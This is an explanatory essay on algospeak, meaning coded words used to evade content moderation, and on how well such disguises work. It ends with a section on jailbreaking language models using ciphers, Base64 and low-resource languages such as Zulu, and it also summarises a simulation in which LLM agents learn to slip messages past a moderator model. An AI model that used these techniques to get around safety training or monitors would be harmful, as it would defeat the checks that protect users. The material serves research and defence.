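Zhao's figures cover what creators feared but not whether the altered captions fared any better. To judge that, it helps to consider separately whether a platform removes a post, shows it to fewer people, or stops it from earning advertising money.

#### Removal

Removal is the easiest of these to establish because the creator can see it. In BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), the comedian Alex Pearlman says that TikTok took down several of his videos about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein on a single day, while Instagram and YouTube left them up. TikTok rejected his appeals and put strikes on his account, which can threaten a creator's income. He never learned which rule he had broken. He began calling Epstein "the Island Man", after Epstein's private island.

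The other platforms kept the videos, which suggests that TikTok removed them because of its own rules or filters. The name "Epstein" may not have been the reason, since a moderator or classifier might have objected to something else in the videos. Pearlman kept making videos about Epstein, but the BBC doesn't report whether those with the code name were less likely to be removed.

The best evidence that a changed word can defeat a platform's filter is still Instagram's restriction of particular hashtags, after which the communities carried on under different ones. But changing a word won't prevent every removal. Hindustan Times' *Seggs, grape, unalive* quotes Arpit Sharma, who makes political videos and lost two of them on Instagram after criticising an Indian politician. He now chooses his words carefully, but he worries about a law that lets the government order platforms to block content.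 A changed spelling won't hide a video's meaning from an official who has already watched it.

#### Reach

A creator can't easily tell that a platform has reduced a video's reach unless the platform says so, which it sometimes does. Meta, which owns Instagram, told the sexual health educator Tanaya Narendra that it would no longer recommend her account to people who didn't already follow her. It had flagged some of her videos for sexual content, although she describes them as medical information. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta also openly limited political content across its platforms.

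So reduced reach is real, but neither example shows that a single word in a post causes it. The platforms deny that it does. A YouTube spokesperson told the BBC that the company has no list of banned or restricted words, and Meta and TikTok also called the idea a myth. All three say they always notify users when they remove or suppress a post.

The platforms' past conduct gives creators some reason to doubt such assurances. Documents leaked in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress videos by people who were poor, disabled, LGBTQ+ or, in the documents' word, "ugly". TikTok called this a blunt measure against bullying and said it had ended. In 2023 it admitted it had a tool for making chosen videos go viral. The BBC and Human Rights Watch each found that Facebook and Instagram had restricted Palestinian users and content after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. Meta acknowledged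 mistakes but denied suppressing anyone deliberately. But these cases concern groups of people and subjects, and a platform can suppress either without a list of words.

The denial of a list doesn't rule out that particular words reduce a video's reach. A toxicity classifier contains no blocklist, yet the word "idiot" raises its score. If a platform uses a similar classifier to decide what to recommend, "kill" could reduce a video's audience even though nobody at the company put the word on a list. YouTube says that it considers context and that words can have different meanings, but the absence of a list wouldn't show that its systems do this well.

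Creators can't tell from their viewing figures whether a platform is suppressing their videos. Pearlman says his TikTok videos fail when he tells viewers to go to his YouTube channel, and he suspects TikTok of punishing him for promoting a competitor. TikTok denies this and says it recommends videos according to how likely each user is to interact with them. The videos may fail simply because viewers lose interest when someone advertises another channel.

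A code word can increase a video's audience without getting it past a filter, so viewing figures can be very misleading about whether algospeak works. This probably happened during the 2025 protests against immigration raids in the United States. People posted videos of marching crowds in Los Angeles and described them as a "music festival", supposedly so that platforms wouldn't hide them. The linguist Adam Aleksic, who wrote the book *Algospeak*, found no evidence that platforms were suppressing news of the protests. He argues that people engaged with the "festival" videos because they enjoyed being in on the joke. These videos therefore did better than ordinary ones about the protests, and their success convinced more people that the censorship was real.

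Aleksic doesn't think all such beliefs are mistaken. In TimesLIVE's *How algorithms are transforming the way we communicate* (2025), he says that TikTok does suppress "kill". The BBC objects to claims like this on the grounds that if TikTok really wanted to limit videos about murder, it would surely have suppressed "unalive" by now. The objection is reasonable, especially since Douyin says it can moderate sensitive words even when users alter them. But Instagram's users kept altered hashtags going while the originals were restricted, so the survival of a substitute doesn't prove that the original word was safe.

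A proper test would change only the word. Suppose a researcher prepares 400 short videos, each with one caption that says "kill" and another that says "unalive", and tosses a coin to decide which version of each to post. The two groups would be equally interesting on average, so if TikTok offered the "kill" videos to far fewer people, the word would be the likely cause. The researcher would need to count how many people received each video in its first minutes, before viewers' reactions to the code word could affect its spread. A creator who compares last week's video with this week's can't separate the effect of the word from the effects of viewers' reactions and other differences between the videos. A platform could do so from its own records, if it let independent researchers check them.

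*We are going to kill "unalive"* (Dash, 2026), which criticizes the word, suggests that the penalty for using the ordinary term may exist only in users' minds, because nobody is willing to use it and find out. Few creators have much reason to try, since someone who lives off their videos would rather use a possibly useless euphemism than risk ruining a post.

#### Advertising income

A platform can leave a video up but refuse to run ads on it. A column in The Herald says that TikTok and YouTube require larger accounts to use algospeak if they want to keep earning, but it cites no such rule. In 2019 a group of LGBTQ+ creators sued YouTube, claiming that it had removed ads from videos containing words such as "gay" or "trans". A court dismissed the case, and YouTube says it never had such a policy. Also in 2019, users published a list of English words that they believed would make a YouTube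 video lose its ads. Zhao notes that the list covers many of the same topics as the Chinese dictionary. The overlap is suggestive, but creators in both countries could have come up with the same topics by guessing what advertisers dislike.

Sarah Roberts, who studies content moderation at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the BBC that money drives platforms' decisions more than politics does, because platforms earn it from advertisers and want content that advertisers are comfortable with. If she is right, creators who say "unalive" may be trying to reassure advertisers, whose preferences do influence platforms. That doesn't establish that the word affects what creators earn.

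The evidence that algospeak works is therefore strongest where a filter matches text and users can see the result, as with Instagram's search. Algospeak plausibly helps people avoid removals on TikTok, because so many creators describe penalties for harmless uses of a word. The evidence that it protects reach and income consists mostly of people's beliefs, which may be right about some words and platforms and wrong about others.

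### What people lose by avoiding a word

Some of the audience may not understand a code word that gets past a filter. Pearlman says that many viewers don't know whom he means by "the Island Man". Dash finds that most people born in the twentieth century don't know what "unalive" means, unless they have children or study internet culture. In 2023 the actor Julia Fox left an unsympathetic reply to a TikTok video about "mascara" because she thought it was about make-up. The man who made the video was using the word as code to describe a sexual assault. She later apologised.

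A second complaint is that algospeak makes serious subjects sound silly. In *Say what?*, an opinion piece in a Canadian student newspaper, Grierson (2026) argues that it causes misunderstandings and trivialises important topics, and that people may be using it to avoid restrictions that don't exist. The Herald's column gives the example of a TikTok user who talks about a man who "unalived" himself, his wife and his children while she demonstrates an eyebrow pencil. The word sounds flippant there, though saying "killed" during the demonstration would have been little more respectful. These are opinions supported by examples, and they don't show that people who grow up with "unalive" take death less seriously.

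The burden on the speaker is better documented, and it falls heavily on people who discuss health, sexuality or their own identity. Narendra encourages her patients to name their body parts without shame, but spells "sex" as "seggs" in her subtitles. She told Hindustan Times that she feels compelled to "infantilise" her language. Another sex educator, Plumb, says in the Press Council of South Africa's *The other side of content moderation* that TikTok flagged or removed countless videos on subjects it doesn't explicitly ban. She also started writing "seggs", and eventually lost her account. Six of the 19 creators Klug and colleagues interviewed said the benefits didn't make up for the frustration. One complained of spending more time dodging the moderation software than making helpful videos.

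Counts of altered words don't include what people decide not to post at all. The Bengaluru comedian Danish Sait filmed an episode of his YouTube series in a gun shop but didn't upload it, because friends warned him that the platform might take down the video or his whole channel. Since the platform never received the video, its records contain no sign of the loss.

Aleksic is more cheerful about algospeak. He told TimesLIVE that he finds the censorship alarming but thinks it "beautiful" that people always find ways to say what they want. In WILL's radio interview *From cool to selfie to slay, linguist's book explores evolution of language*, he traces "unalive" from a 2013 Spider-Man joke to a mental health community on TikTok, whose members needed a way to share their stories and point each other to help. If TikTok was suppressing "kill" and "suicide", using an odd word was clearly better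 than staying silent. If it wasn't, the word gave the community little that plain speech couldn't have, except perhaps a sense of belonging.

Altered spelling keeps conversations about recovery from eating disorders going, but it also helped Instagram users encourage each other to starve. A platform that wants to make algospeak unnecessary therefore can't simply stop moderating. It would have to restrict harmful posts without penalising everyone else who uses the same words, and then persuade creators that it does so.

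Zhao doubts that teaching people about proper usage would stop algospeak, especially while governments still restrict what people may say. Zhao recommends clearer rules and more accurate moderation, which should help restore users' trust in the platforms. Zhao also argues that algospeak strengthens the restrictions it is meant to escape. Each creator who writes "kill" with a stray letter suggests to others that the plain word is dangerous, even if no filter has flagged it. Creators also post the same video on several platforms, so habits formed under Douyin's rules appear on YouTube, where those rules don't apply.

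People avoid some subjects even when they could disguise the words. Chinese internet users have invented many altered versions of Xi Jinping's name, but Zhao's dictionary contains hardly any of them. According to Zhao, the creators it covers probably avoid the subject altogether because they expect severe penalties.

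## How much disguise can a message bear before its readers are lost?

Almost all readers will recognize "1d10t" as "idiot", but most may be unable to follow a sentence in which emoji replace half the words. The more heavily someone disguises a public message, the more likely both the filter and the readers are to miss its meaning. The disguise therefore works only if it gets the message past the filter while enough readers can still understand it.

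### Two falling curves

Fillies and colleagues model both failures with a logistic curve, which stays almost flat at first, then drops steeply and levels off near zero. If *d* is the amount of disguise, the share of readers who still understand the message is

`U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (d − m)))`

The midpoint *m* is the amount of disguise at which half the readers are lost, and the steepness *k* determines how suddenly that happens. The share of messages that a filter detects follows a curve of the same form, with its own midpoint and steepness.

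Suppose *d* is the number of disguised words in a sentence. In this invented example, the readers' midpoint is 4 words, the filter's is 2, and both curves have a steepness of 1.5. With three disguised words, the readers' exponent is 1.5 × (3 − 4) = −1.5, so 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82%, of readers still understand the sentence. The filter's exponent is 1.5 × (3 − 2) = 1.5, so it detects 1 / (1 + e^(1.5)), or about 18%, of such sentences.

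| Disguised words | Understood | Detected | Understood and not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% | 5% |
| 1 | 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 2 | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| 3 | 82% | 18% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 5% | 48% |
| 5 | 18% | 1% | 18% |

The last column is the share of readers who understand the sentence multiplied by the chance that the filter misses it. Fillies and colleagues define the sender's best choice as the amount of disguise that maximizes this product, which here is three words. Disguising more words helps the sentence get past the filter but leaves fewer readers able to understand it, and beyond three words that loss outweighs the gain.

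This works only if the filter fails before the readers do. If the two midpoints are swapped, so that readers are lost at two words and the filter at four, the product never rises above about 3%. The sender would then do better to use another kind of disguise or find readers who know more.

### Seven disguises at five strengths

In May 2026, Fillies and colleagues published an experiment that measured both curves on the same texts. They wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long, such as a false claim that masks deprive the brain of oxygen. GPT-4o classified each one as misinformation and listed the six words that contributed most to that classification. A researcher then disguised each sentence using each of the seven algospeak strategies at five levels, from about 10% to about 50% of the sentence, starting with the word that contributed most. This produced 700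 disguised sentences.

Seven language models did two tasks with these sentences. In the detection task, they judged whether each sentence contained misinformation. In the understanding task, they tried to restore the original words. The table gives the midpoints for one of them, GPT-4o-mini, in disguised words per sentence.

| Strategy | Detection falls to half | Reconstruction falls to half |
|---|---|---|
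| Code words | 2.7 | 0.85 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Misspelling that forms a known word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Spelling by sound | 5.2 | Not reached |
| Misspelling that forms an unknown word | Not reached | Not reached |

Code words were the most effective way to avoid detection. GPT-4o-mini missed 80% of the misinformation when sentences contained four of them. Misspellings such as "@" for "a" had little effect on the model's ability to detect misinformation or restore the original words, and it still flagged more than 80% of sentences with five misspelled words. Spellings by sound, such as "Kovit" for "Covid", were only slightly harder for it to detect and restore.

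The choice of disguise usually mattered more than the choice of model. As disguise increased, detection showed a statistically significant decline in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, and reconstruction did in 33.

#### Badly fitting curves

The individual midpoints are much less certain than these general trends. For misspellings that form unknown words, GPT-4o-mini's results hardly fell, so the fitted curve described them worse than a horizontal line would have. The study lists a midpoint of 6.0 for both tasks, although it tested no sentence beyond level five. This is probably the highest value that the fitting program allowed. Across all seven models, 17 of the 49 detection midpoints are almost exactly 5.1, presumably for the same reason. Some of the reconstruction midpoints are negative, which would mean that a model had lost half the words even in undisguised text.

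The tables also have problems. The Mistral and Qwen models come from different companies, yet their reconstruction midpoints match to four decimal places for five of the seven strategies, which looks like a copying mistake or an artefact of the fitting. GPT-4o-mini's detection midpoint for code words is 2.71 in one table and 3.70 in another. The model missed 80% of sentences with four code words. The lower midpoint fits that result better, because its curve predicts 87%, while a midpoint of 3.70 with the same steepness predicts 61%.

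Fillies and colleagues' results give little support to their suggestion that moderators benefit when users switch from paraphrases to abbreviations. They expect abbreviations to be easier to detect and harder to understand, but all seven models had a higher reconstruction midpoint for abbreviations than for paraphrases, and only two had a higher detection midpoint.

### Understanding a sentence without recovering its words

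People use code words and others understand them, but GPT-4o-mini's results, taken at face value, imply that code words are almost useless. When a sentence contained one code word, the model restored the original in only 40% of cases, and its detection curve puts the detection rate at about 93%. At those rates, about 3% of messages (40% of the undetected 7%) would be both understood and undetected. With more code words, reconstruction falls almost to zero.

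The two tasks probably measure different things. Detection requires one judgement about a whole sentence, and the undisguised words may be enough to make it. Reconstruction requires the missing word, with a similarity score of at least 95%. If a code word stands for "oxygen" and the model outputs "air", it has recovered the meaning of the false claim about masks but probably fails the test. A reconstruction midpoint of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that readers stop understanding the message after one code word.

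The experiment also had no human readers. Language models may recognise obscure abbreviations that most people don't know, and miss a joke that most teenagers understand. Models also differ a lot in what they can read. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, was much better at restoring emoji than Llama 3.1, with a midpoint of 4.3 compared with 0.8. Fillies and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say experiments with people are still needed.

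### Chinese homophones and human readers

An older study did test both sides of the trade-off, evading the filter and staying readable, outside the laboratory. In *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015) disguised posts that had already disappeared from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. Users there had long replaced sensitive words with others that sound the same. The best-known substitute is 河蟹 ("river crab"), which sounds almost like 和谐 ("harmonise"), itself slang for censorship.

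A famous substitute is easy to add to a blocklist, so the researchers wrote a program that varied its choices. For each character in a sensitive word, it looked for other characters with the same sound, ignoring tone. It ranked the combinations by how common their characters were and picked one of the top 20 at random. Unlike "river crab", many of the results had no meaning of their own.

#### How long the posts lasted

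The researchers posted 608 previously censored messages from new accounts, each once in its original wording and once disguised, and watched them for 48 hours. Other users could see 576 of the disguised posts and 552 of the originals. Among posts that Weibo later removed individually, the disguised ones lasted 3.94 hours on average and the originals 1.3 hours.

But after 48 hours, about 41% of the published posts in each group were gone. The disguise seems to have helped posts get past the keyword filter but not to have protected them from later removal. Weibo also employed human censors, who could presumably read a homophone as well as other users could. Disguise gives a sender no advantage over a moderator who understands everything the intended readers do.

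The threefold difference in survival is also less reliable than it sounds, because it compares 177 disguised posts with only 31 originals. Most of the other missing originals apparently disappeared when Weibo blocked or froze whole accounts, and the average excludes them. More than half of all the originals survived the 48 hours without disguise. The researchers suggest that the censors were less interested in old news or in new accounts without followers. Even so, a few extra hours could matter for a post about something happening that day.

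#### What readers recovered

To test understanding, the researchers showed 608 disguised posts to 22 paid workers who were native Chinese readers. Three workers read each post. They reported difficulty in only 52 of the 1,824 readings, and 605 of the posts were understood by at least two of their three readers. However, the workers guessed all the original words in just 30% of readings, and at least half of the words in 60%.

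A test that required exact reconstruction would therefore have scored these readers far below the level of understanding they reported. This supports the suspicion that Fillies and colleagues' reconstruction task is too strict. However, the readers may have overestimated their understanding, since someone can misunderstand a post without noticing. They also knew from the instructions that some words had been replaced by homophones, which an ordinary Weibo user would have to work out first.

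Only three posts confused two of their three readers. One was a reply shown without the conversation around it. The other two were about events nearly two years old, and the program had replaced all the important names and terms. People following the news when those posts first appeared might have understood them.

The censors could have added the homophones to their blocklist, but many of them also occur by chance in innocent text. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues estimated that the disguises for one keyword would match about 47,000 innocent posts a day. A censor reading 50 posts a minute would need more than 15 hours to check them. For all 422 keywords in the study, the total would be nearly 20 million posts a day, or a fifth of Weibo's traffic at the time. This assumes that few posts match more than one keyword, and that censors have no better way to decode the text than reading it themselves.

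### Words that only insiders recognise

The readers of those two old posts needed to know the news, while other disguises depend on knowing a group's customs. In the logistic model, this shared knowledge moves the readers' midpoint to the right, so they can follow a more heavily disguised message. The filter's midpoint stays where it is unless its developers learn the same things.

A dog whistle uses this difference to divide its human audience. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, give the example of "cosmopolitan", which means "worldly" to most people and "Jewish" to some antisemites. Insiders understand the second meaning because they recognise both the word and the kind of person who uses it that way. Everyone else takes the word literally, and if someone objects, the speaker can claim to have meant only the literal sense.

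So the sender doesn't want everyone to understand, and a message that 95% of its readers take literally may be working as intended. The risk is that too many people learn the code. In the 1988 US presidential election, an advertisement supporting George Bush featured Willie Horton, a Black man serving a sentence for murder who had committed rape while on leave from prison. Critics soon called the advertisement racist. In speeches to Congress, Horton's name was at first associated with very conservative speakers, but it quickly became more common among liberal ones. Mendelsohn and colleagues conclude that the name no longer worked as a dog whistle.

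#### Telling a reader to look for a code

Mendelsohn and colleagues collected 340 dog whistles and asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, what they meant. Its answers included the hidden meaning 8.5% of the time when the question neither defined a dog whistle nor hinted at a secret meaning, and 54.3% of the time when it did both. Many of these codes were evidently in GPT-3's training data, but it rarely gave their hidden meanings without such help. The Weibo readers had similar help, because their instructions told them to expect homophones.

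GPT-3 did better with terms from political speeches (56.0% correct) than with those from internet forums (29.4%). Firoozfar and colleagues' tests on TikTok and Bluesky posts showed that newer models can spot a good deal of coded language without such help. But a list of codes is not enough, because most dog whistles also have a harmless meaning that may be more common. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) gives the example of "soy", which most people use for the bean but some insiders use to call a person weak and effeminate.

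#### Lower toxicity scores

Mendelsohn and colleagues also tested how dog whistles affect Perspective's toxicity scores. They took 237 hateful sentence templates and filled the gap for a group's name with an ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle, producing 7,665 sentences about Black, Jewish or transgender people. For all three groups, the sentences with dog whistles got lower average scores for toxicity, severe toxicity and attacks on identity than either of the other versions.

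More surprisingly, sentences with slurs scored lower on average than sentences with the groups' ordinary names. Perspective nearly always raised the score for the best-known slur against Black people, but it seems not to have identified many of the other slurs as references to a group, so an unfamiliar slur can hide a message from a classifier as well as a code word can.

The test probably makes dog whistles look a little too easy to detect, because the rest of each sentence was openly hateful, for example calling a group disgusting, and a politician's speech wouldn't contain that clue. It probably also makes them look a little too hard to detect, because a lower score for "cosmopolitans are disgusting" is partly correct, since insulting well-travelled people is less serious than insulting Jews. Perspective would need information about the speaker and the audience to choose between the two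 readings.

### The company names of 2016

In September 2016, racists on Twitter began a campaign they called Operation Google, in which they replaced the names of the groups they attacked with the names of technology companies and products. "Googles" meant Black people and "skypes" meant Jews. According to *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* (Magu, Joshi and Luo, 2017), the purpose was to avoid breaking the platforms' rules on abuse and to get past automatic systems such as Google's Conversation AI, the project behind Perspective.

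Nobody could work out this code from the sound or spelling of the words, but anyone could learn it in a minute, so it was easy to spread and equally easy to expose. The researchers' collection of tweets begins on 23 September, the day of the first reported use. In one tweet, the writer warned a racist that other people now knew what the words meant.

Exposing the code words helped human readers more than it helped blocklists, because a filter that blocks "skype" also blocks messages about video calls. Magu and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the surrounding words, using 1,048 hateful tweets and 951 others that contained the code words. The strongest clues included the hashtag "#altright" and the triple parentheses that antisemites put around Jewish names.

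The classifier labelled 79% of the tweets correctly. It missed 17% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged 25% of the rest, which included literal uses of the words and tweets that mentioned the code to defend its targets. If one in twenty tweets containing the code words were hateful, the classifier would wrongly flag more than five tweets for every hateful one it caught. It had also learned one group's habits during an election campaign, and those habits would be less useful as clues once the group changed its hashtags.

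### Agents that practise evasion

Senders can also improve a disguise by seeing what fails. In *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of language-model agents try to pass information through a moderated chat. In one scenario, each agent had to convey a four-digit password without mentioning numbers. In the other, a buyer and a seller arranged an illegal pet sale. A keyword filter and another language model checked every exchange and stopped the conversation if they found a violation.

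The agents kept a written list of strategies, some for avoiding the moderator and some for being understood. After each round, they updated the list, favouring strategies that had worked while still trying less-used ones. They also merged old strategies and wrote new ones based on their mistakes. The researchers ran 50 rounds, repeated this 15 times for each condition, and compared four models.

Conversations generally grew longer in later rounds and the agents passed on more information, though neither rose steadily. Accuracy stayed low for passwords and was noticeably higher for pets, where there was more to hint at. One buyer asked for a "tropical chatterbird" (a parrot) and offered to pay in "Rising Sun coins" (Japanese yen).

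Practice may not have let the agents escape the trade-off, even though detection and misunderstanding seem to have fallen together. Better disguises may well have helped with both, but part of the joint improvement comes from the scoring. Any conversation that the moderator stopped received an accuracy of zero, so avoiding the moderator would raise the average accuracy even if the agents became no better at explaining themselves. Cai and colleagues did no formal statistical tests, and the results varied a good deal between rounds and models.

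Forty people then rated a sample of the conversations for qualities such as clarity and realism, and most of the average scores were 3.4 or more out of 5. The raters saw only successful conversations, all by GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models overall, and they knew that the speakers were trying to get past a moderator. Some still found the talk of pets forced, and a moderator might have noticed this too.

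Cai and colleagues report that the agents relied on analogies and hints and rarely invented true code words, and suggest that this is because commercial models' training favours conventional language. The agents also had little reason to build a code, because each was talking privately and needed to be understood only by one partner, who already knew they were discussing pets. A public code word has to spread among strangers, some of whom will change it or never learn it, and the simulation did not include that process.

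## Why did ciphers, encodings and less-used languages get past language models' safety training?

Words disguised for other people have to stay readable to them, but a request to a language model only has to be readable to the model. Large models can interpret text that almost nobody could read at sight, such as text in the ROT13 cipher. In 2023 researchers found that models sometimes answered harmful requests in ciphers, encodings and less-used languages after refusing the same requests in plain English. The toxicity classifiers that missed "idiiot" failed because they didn't recognize the word, whereas the language models interpreted the request correctly and answered it anyway.

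### What a model can read and what it has learned to refuse

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web. The collection contains many languages, program code, leetspeak and encoded data, and the model learns to read a good deal of this without anyone planning it. Later stages use a smaller and less varied set of examples to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones.

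Ciphers, encodings and less-used languages probably got past safety training because models could read and obey forms of text that the training didn't cover, and so had never learned to refuse requests written in them. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this mismatched generalisation.

A harmless sentence can illustrate this:

| Form | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Plain English | Hello, how are you? |
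| Base64 | SGVsbG8sIGhvdyBhcmUgeW91Pw== |
| Zulu | Sawubona, unjani? |

Base64 is a standard way of writing computer data with 64 common characters, and email programs use it to send attachments. Any decoder can reverse it, so it keeps nothing secret. Zulu has millions of speakers in South Africa but is a low-resource language, meaning developers have little text in it for training models. A large model can probably answer a greeting in English, Zulu or Base64. But its safety training would have included many refusals of harmful requests in English, few or none in Zulu, and very probably none in Base64.

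### The findings of 2023

Wei and colleagues tried various disguises on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, and labelled the responses by hand. In July 2023 they reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests in Base64, 16% in ROT13 and 9% in leetspeak. For Anthropic's Claude v1.3, the figures were 38%, 3% and 0%. When the requests were in plain English, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% and Claude to none.

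The test used so few requests that each one is worth about 3 percentage points. GPT-4's 9% for leetspeak means that three requests got past its safety training, compared with one in plain English. The Base64 result, in which eleven got through, is harder to attribute to chance.

Three months later, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) reported in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of 520 requests machine-translated into Zulu, compared with 1% in English. They too labelled the responses by hand. On the same June 2023 version of GPT-4, Base64 worked on only 0.2% of the requests. The two studies used different requests, but that alone can hardly explain the fall from 34% in the earlier study. Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have added protection against Base64 in the meantime.

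### Testing the explanation

If mismatched generalisation is the cause, a model that can't read a code should be safe from it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4, fits this prediction: it gave a harmful answer to just one of the 32 requests in Base64, and 91% of its responses were unclear because it couldn't make sense of the text. GPT-4 had similar trouble with ROT13, where 62% of its responses were unclear. A model that gets better at reading codes can therefore become easier to attack, unless its safety training also improves. Wei and colleagues expected the problem to grow for this reason, and speculated in 2023 that a future GPT-5 might reliably follow instructions in ROT13.

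The 34% rate for Base64 comes from a test in which both the request and GPT-4's answer were encoded. The rate was 9% when only the request was encoded and 6% when only the answer was, so encoding the request explains only part of the result. The researchers conclude that the opening words of a model's answer influence whether it goes on to refuse, and encoding the answer seems to weaken that influence.

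The instruction to answer in Base64 may also have had its own effect. Wei and colleagues describe a second cause of jailbreaks, competing objectives, in which a model's training to be helpful and follow instructions conflicts with its training to be safe. An odd but harmless-looking instruction about the answer's format could create such a conflict. The 34% probably reflects both causes.

They also couldn't check what the safety training had covered, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish it. They call their account a hypothesis. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treated it as one, calling it prominent but saying that the reasons for the failures were insufficiently understood.

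Researchers have since studied where the failure happens in open models, whose internal numbers they can inspect. A model might not recognise a request in Zulu as harmful, or it might recognise the harm and still not refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues for the second explanation, based on three models and 23 languages. If that is right, developers may only need to connect what a model already recognises with refusal, rather than teach it what is harmful again in every language. But the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the paper cautions that the most advanced models may work differently.

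### Garbled answers and miscounted successes

An attacker who gets past a refusal may still not get a usable answer. Yong and colleagues labelled a response "unclear" if it was nonsense, or if it neither helped with the request nor refused it. The table shows their results for GPT-4 in English and six of the twelve other languages they tested. The last column gives the harmful share of responses, excluding the unclear ones.

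| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear | Harmful share of clear responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Ukrainian | 2% | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% | 14% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% | 47% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% | 49% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% | 76% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% | 86% |

GPT-4 handled Hmong badly. Two-thirds of its responses were unclear, and it often just named the language or translated the request into English. But when it did respond clearly, it nearly always complied. Its ability to refuse had deteriorated much further than its ability to understand, as mismatched generalisation would predict. (The requests it understood may not have been typical, so the last column is only a rough guide.)

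The table also shows how an automatic judge can overcount successes. If a judge counted every response other than a refusal as a success, the success rate would be 95% for Hmong instead of 29%, and 82% for Guarani instead of 16%. Automatic judges have become common because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of responses in dozens of languages, so readers of these studies need to know whether a rate counts only harmful answers or every response that isn't a refusal.

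Careful human labels also leave some doubt about the quality of the answers. Both 2023 studies counted an answer as harmful if it was on topic, without scoring whether it was correct. Wei and colleagues say the answers often looked informative. Yong and colleagues found that many of the translated answers were coherent, but that answers obtained through low-resource languages were less detailed than those from a role-playing jailbreak in English. GPT-4 also sometimes misread the request. For example, when asked to write a "script", meaning a computer program, it took the word to mean a play.

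The study's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests for which at least one of the four low-resource languages worked. It describes an attacker who can try all four and recognise which answer is useful. The four languages' individual rates would combine to about 84% if success in one said nothing about success in another:

`1 − (0.47 × 0.57 × 0.71 × 0.84) ≈ 0.84`

The actual figure is close to that, so a request that failed in one language still had a fair chance of working in another, and an attacker who tried several had a much better chance than with any one alone. The corresponding figure for four high-resource languages (Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi) was 11%.

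ASCII art is a more extreme case. The models that Berezin and colleagues tested in 2025 couldn't make out letters drawn this way, so they could hardly give a useful answer to a request written in them, though a model that could read the letters might.

### Why translation differs from a cipher

A developer can train a model to decline every request in Base64, or can decode the text with a short program and check the result, and few honest users would be worse off. Declining every request in Zulu would shut out Zulu speakers who aren't disguising anything. Yong and colleagues put the number of speakers of low-resource languages at about 1.2 billion.

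These speakers also lose protection when safety training fails in their language. Suppose a teenager asks a chatbot how to live on almost no food. In English, the model might decline to give a plan and suggest somewhere to find help. If it hasn't learned to do this in Zulu, it may write the plan. The teenager isn't trying to get past the safeguards and wouldn't know that the model would have answered differently in English. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tests for this kind of failure by measuring how often models refuse harmful requests in Somali, with no attempt to optimise the wording.

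People who speak several languages also routinely do other things that look like evasion, such as mixing languages within a sentence, writing in dialect, or spelling one language in another's alphabet because of their phone's keyboard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists all of these as possible weaknesses in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The brief adds that safety training can degrade outside English, especially in low-resource or mixed languages.

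Even a perfect translation of an English safety test can miss dangers specific to another country, such as a local extremist group or an insult that only neighbours would recognise. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) compared translated requests with versions that named local people, organisations or events. When the rest of the wording stayed the same, models failed about equally often on both. But fewer than half of the harmful behaviours that appeared with at least one version appeared with both, so testing only translations would have missed many of the failures.

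### How far has the gap closed?

The answer depends on the model and the language, and most of the languages with the best results never had a very large gap.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a system card, or testing report, for Claude Opus 4.6 that included results by language. The model responded harmlessly to 99.1% of harmful requests in English, slightly lower than the 99.6% to 99.9% in Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. But it refused harmless requests more often in Arabic and Hindi (1.1% in each) than in English (0.4%).

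In July 2026, the card for Claude Opus 5 reported only an average for the same seven languages, 96.3%, which could hide differences between them. The model was tested without the extra protections that Anthropic adds in its products. It scored slightly lower than its predecessors, which the card attributes mainly to two subjects, illegal substances and disordered eating. Anthropic changes its tests between releases, so the two cards' scores aren't directly comparable.

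None of the seven languages is low-resource. In 2023, GPT-4 already gave harmful answers to only 3% of requests in Mandarin, 4% in Arabic and 7% in Hindi. Anthropic's figures are good evidence that a developer can close a gap of that size, but they don't show whether the same is true for Zulu or Hmong.

Government institutes have tested a wider range of languages, though on older models. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute with bodies from seven other countries and the European Union. The institutes tested the open models Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, and people checked the responses. On average, 85% of one model's responses and 74% of the other's were acceptable. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15%.

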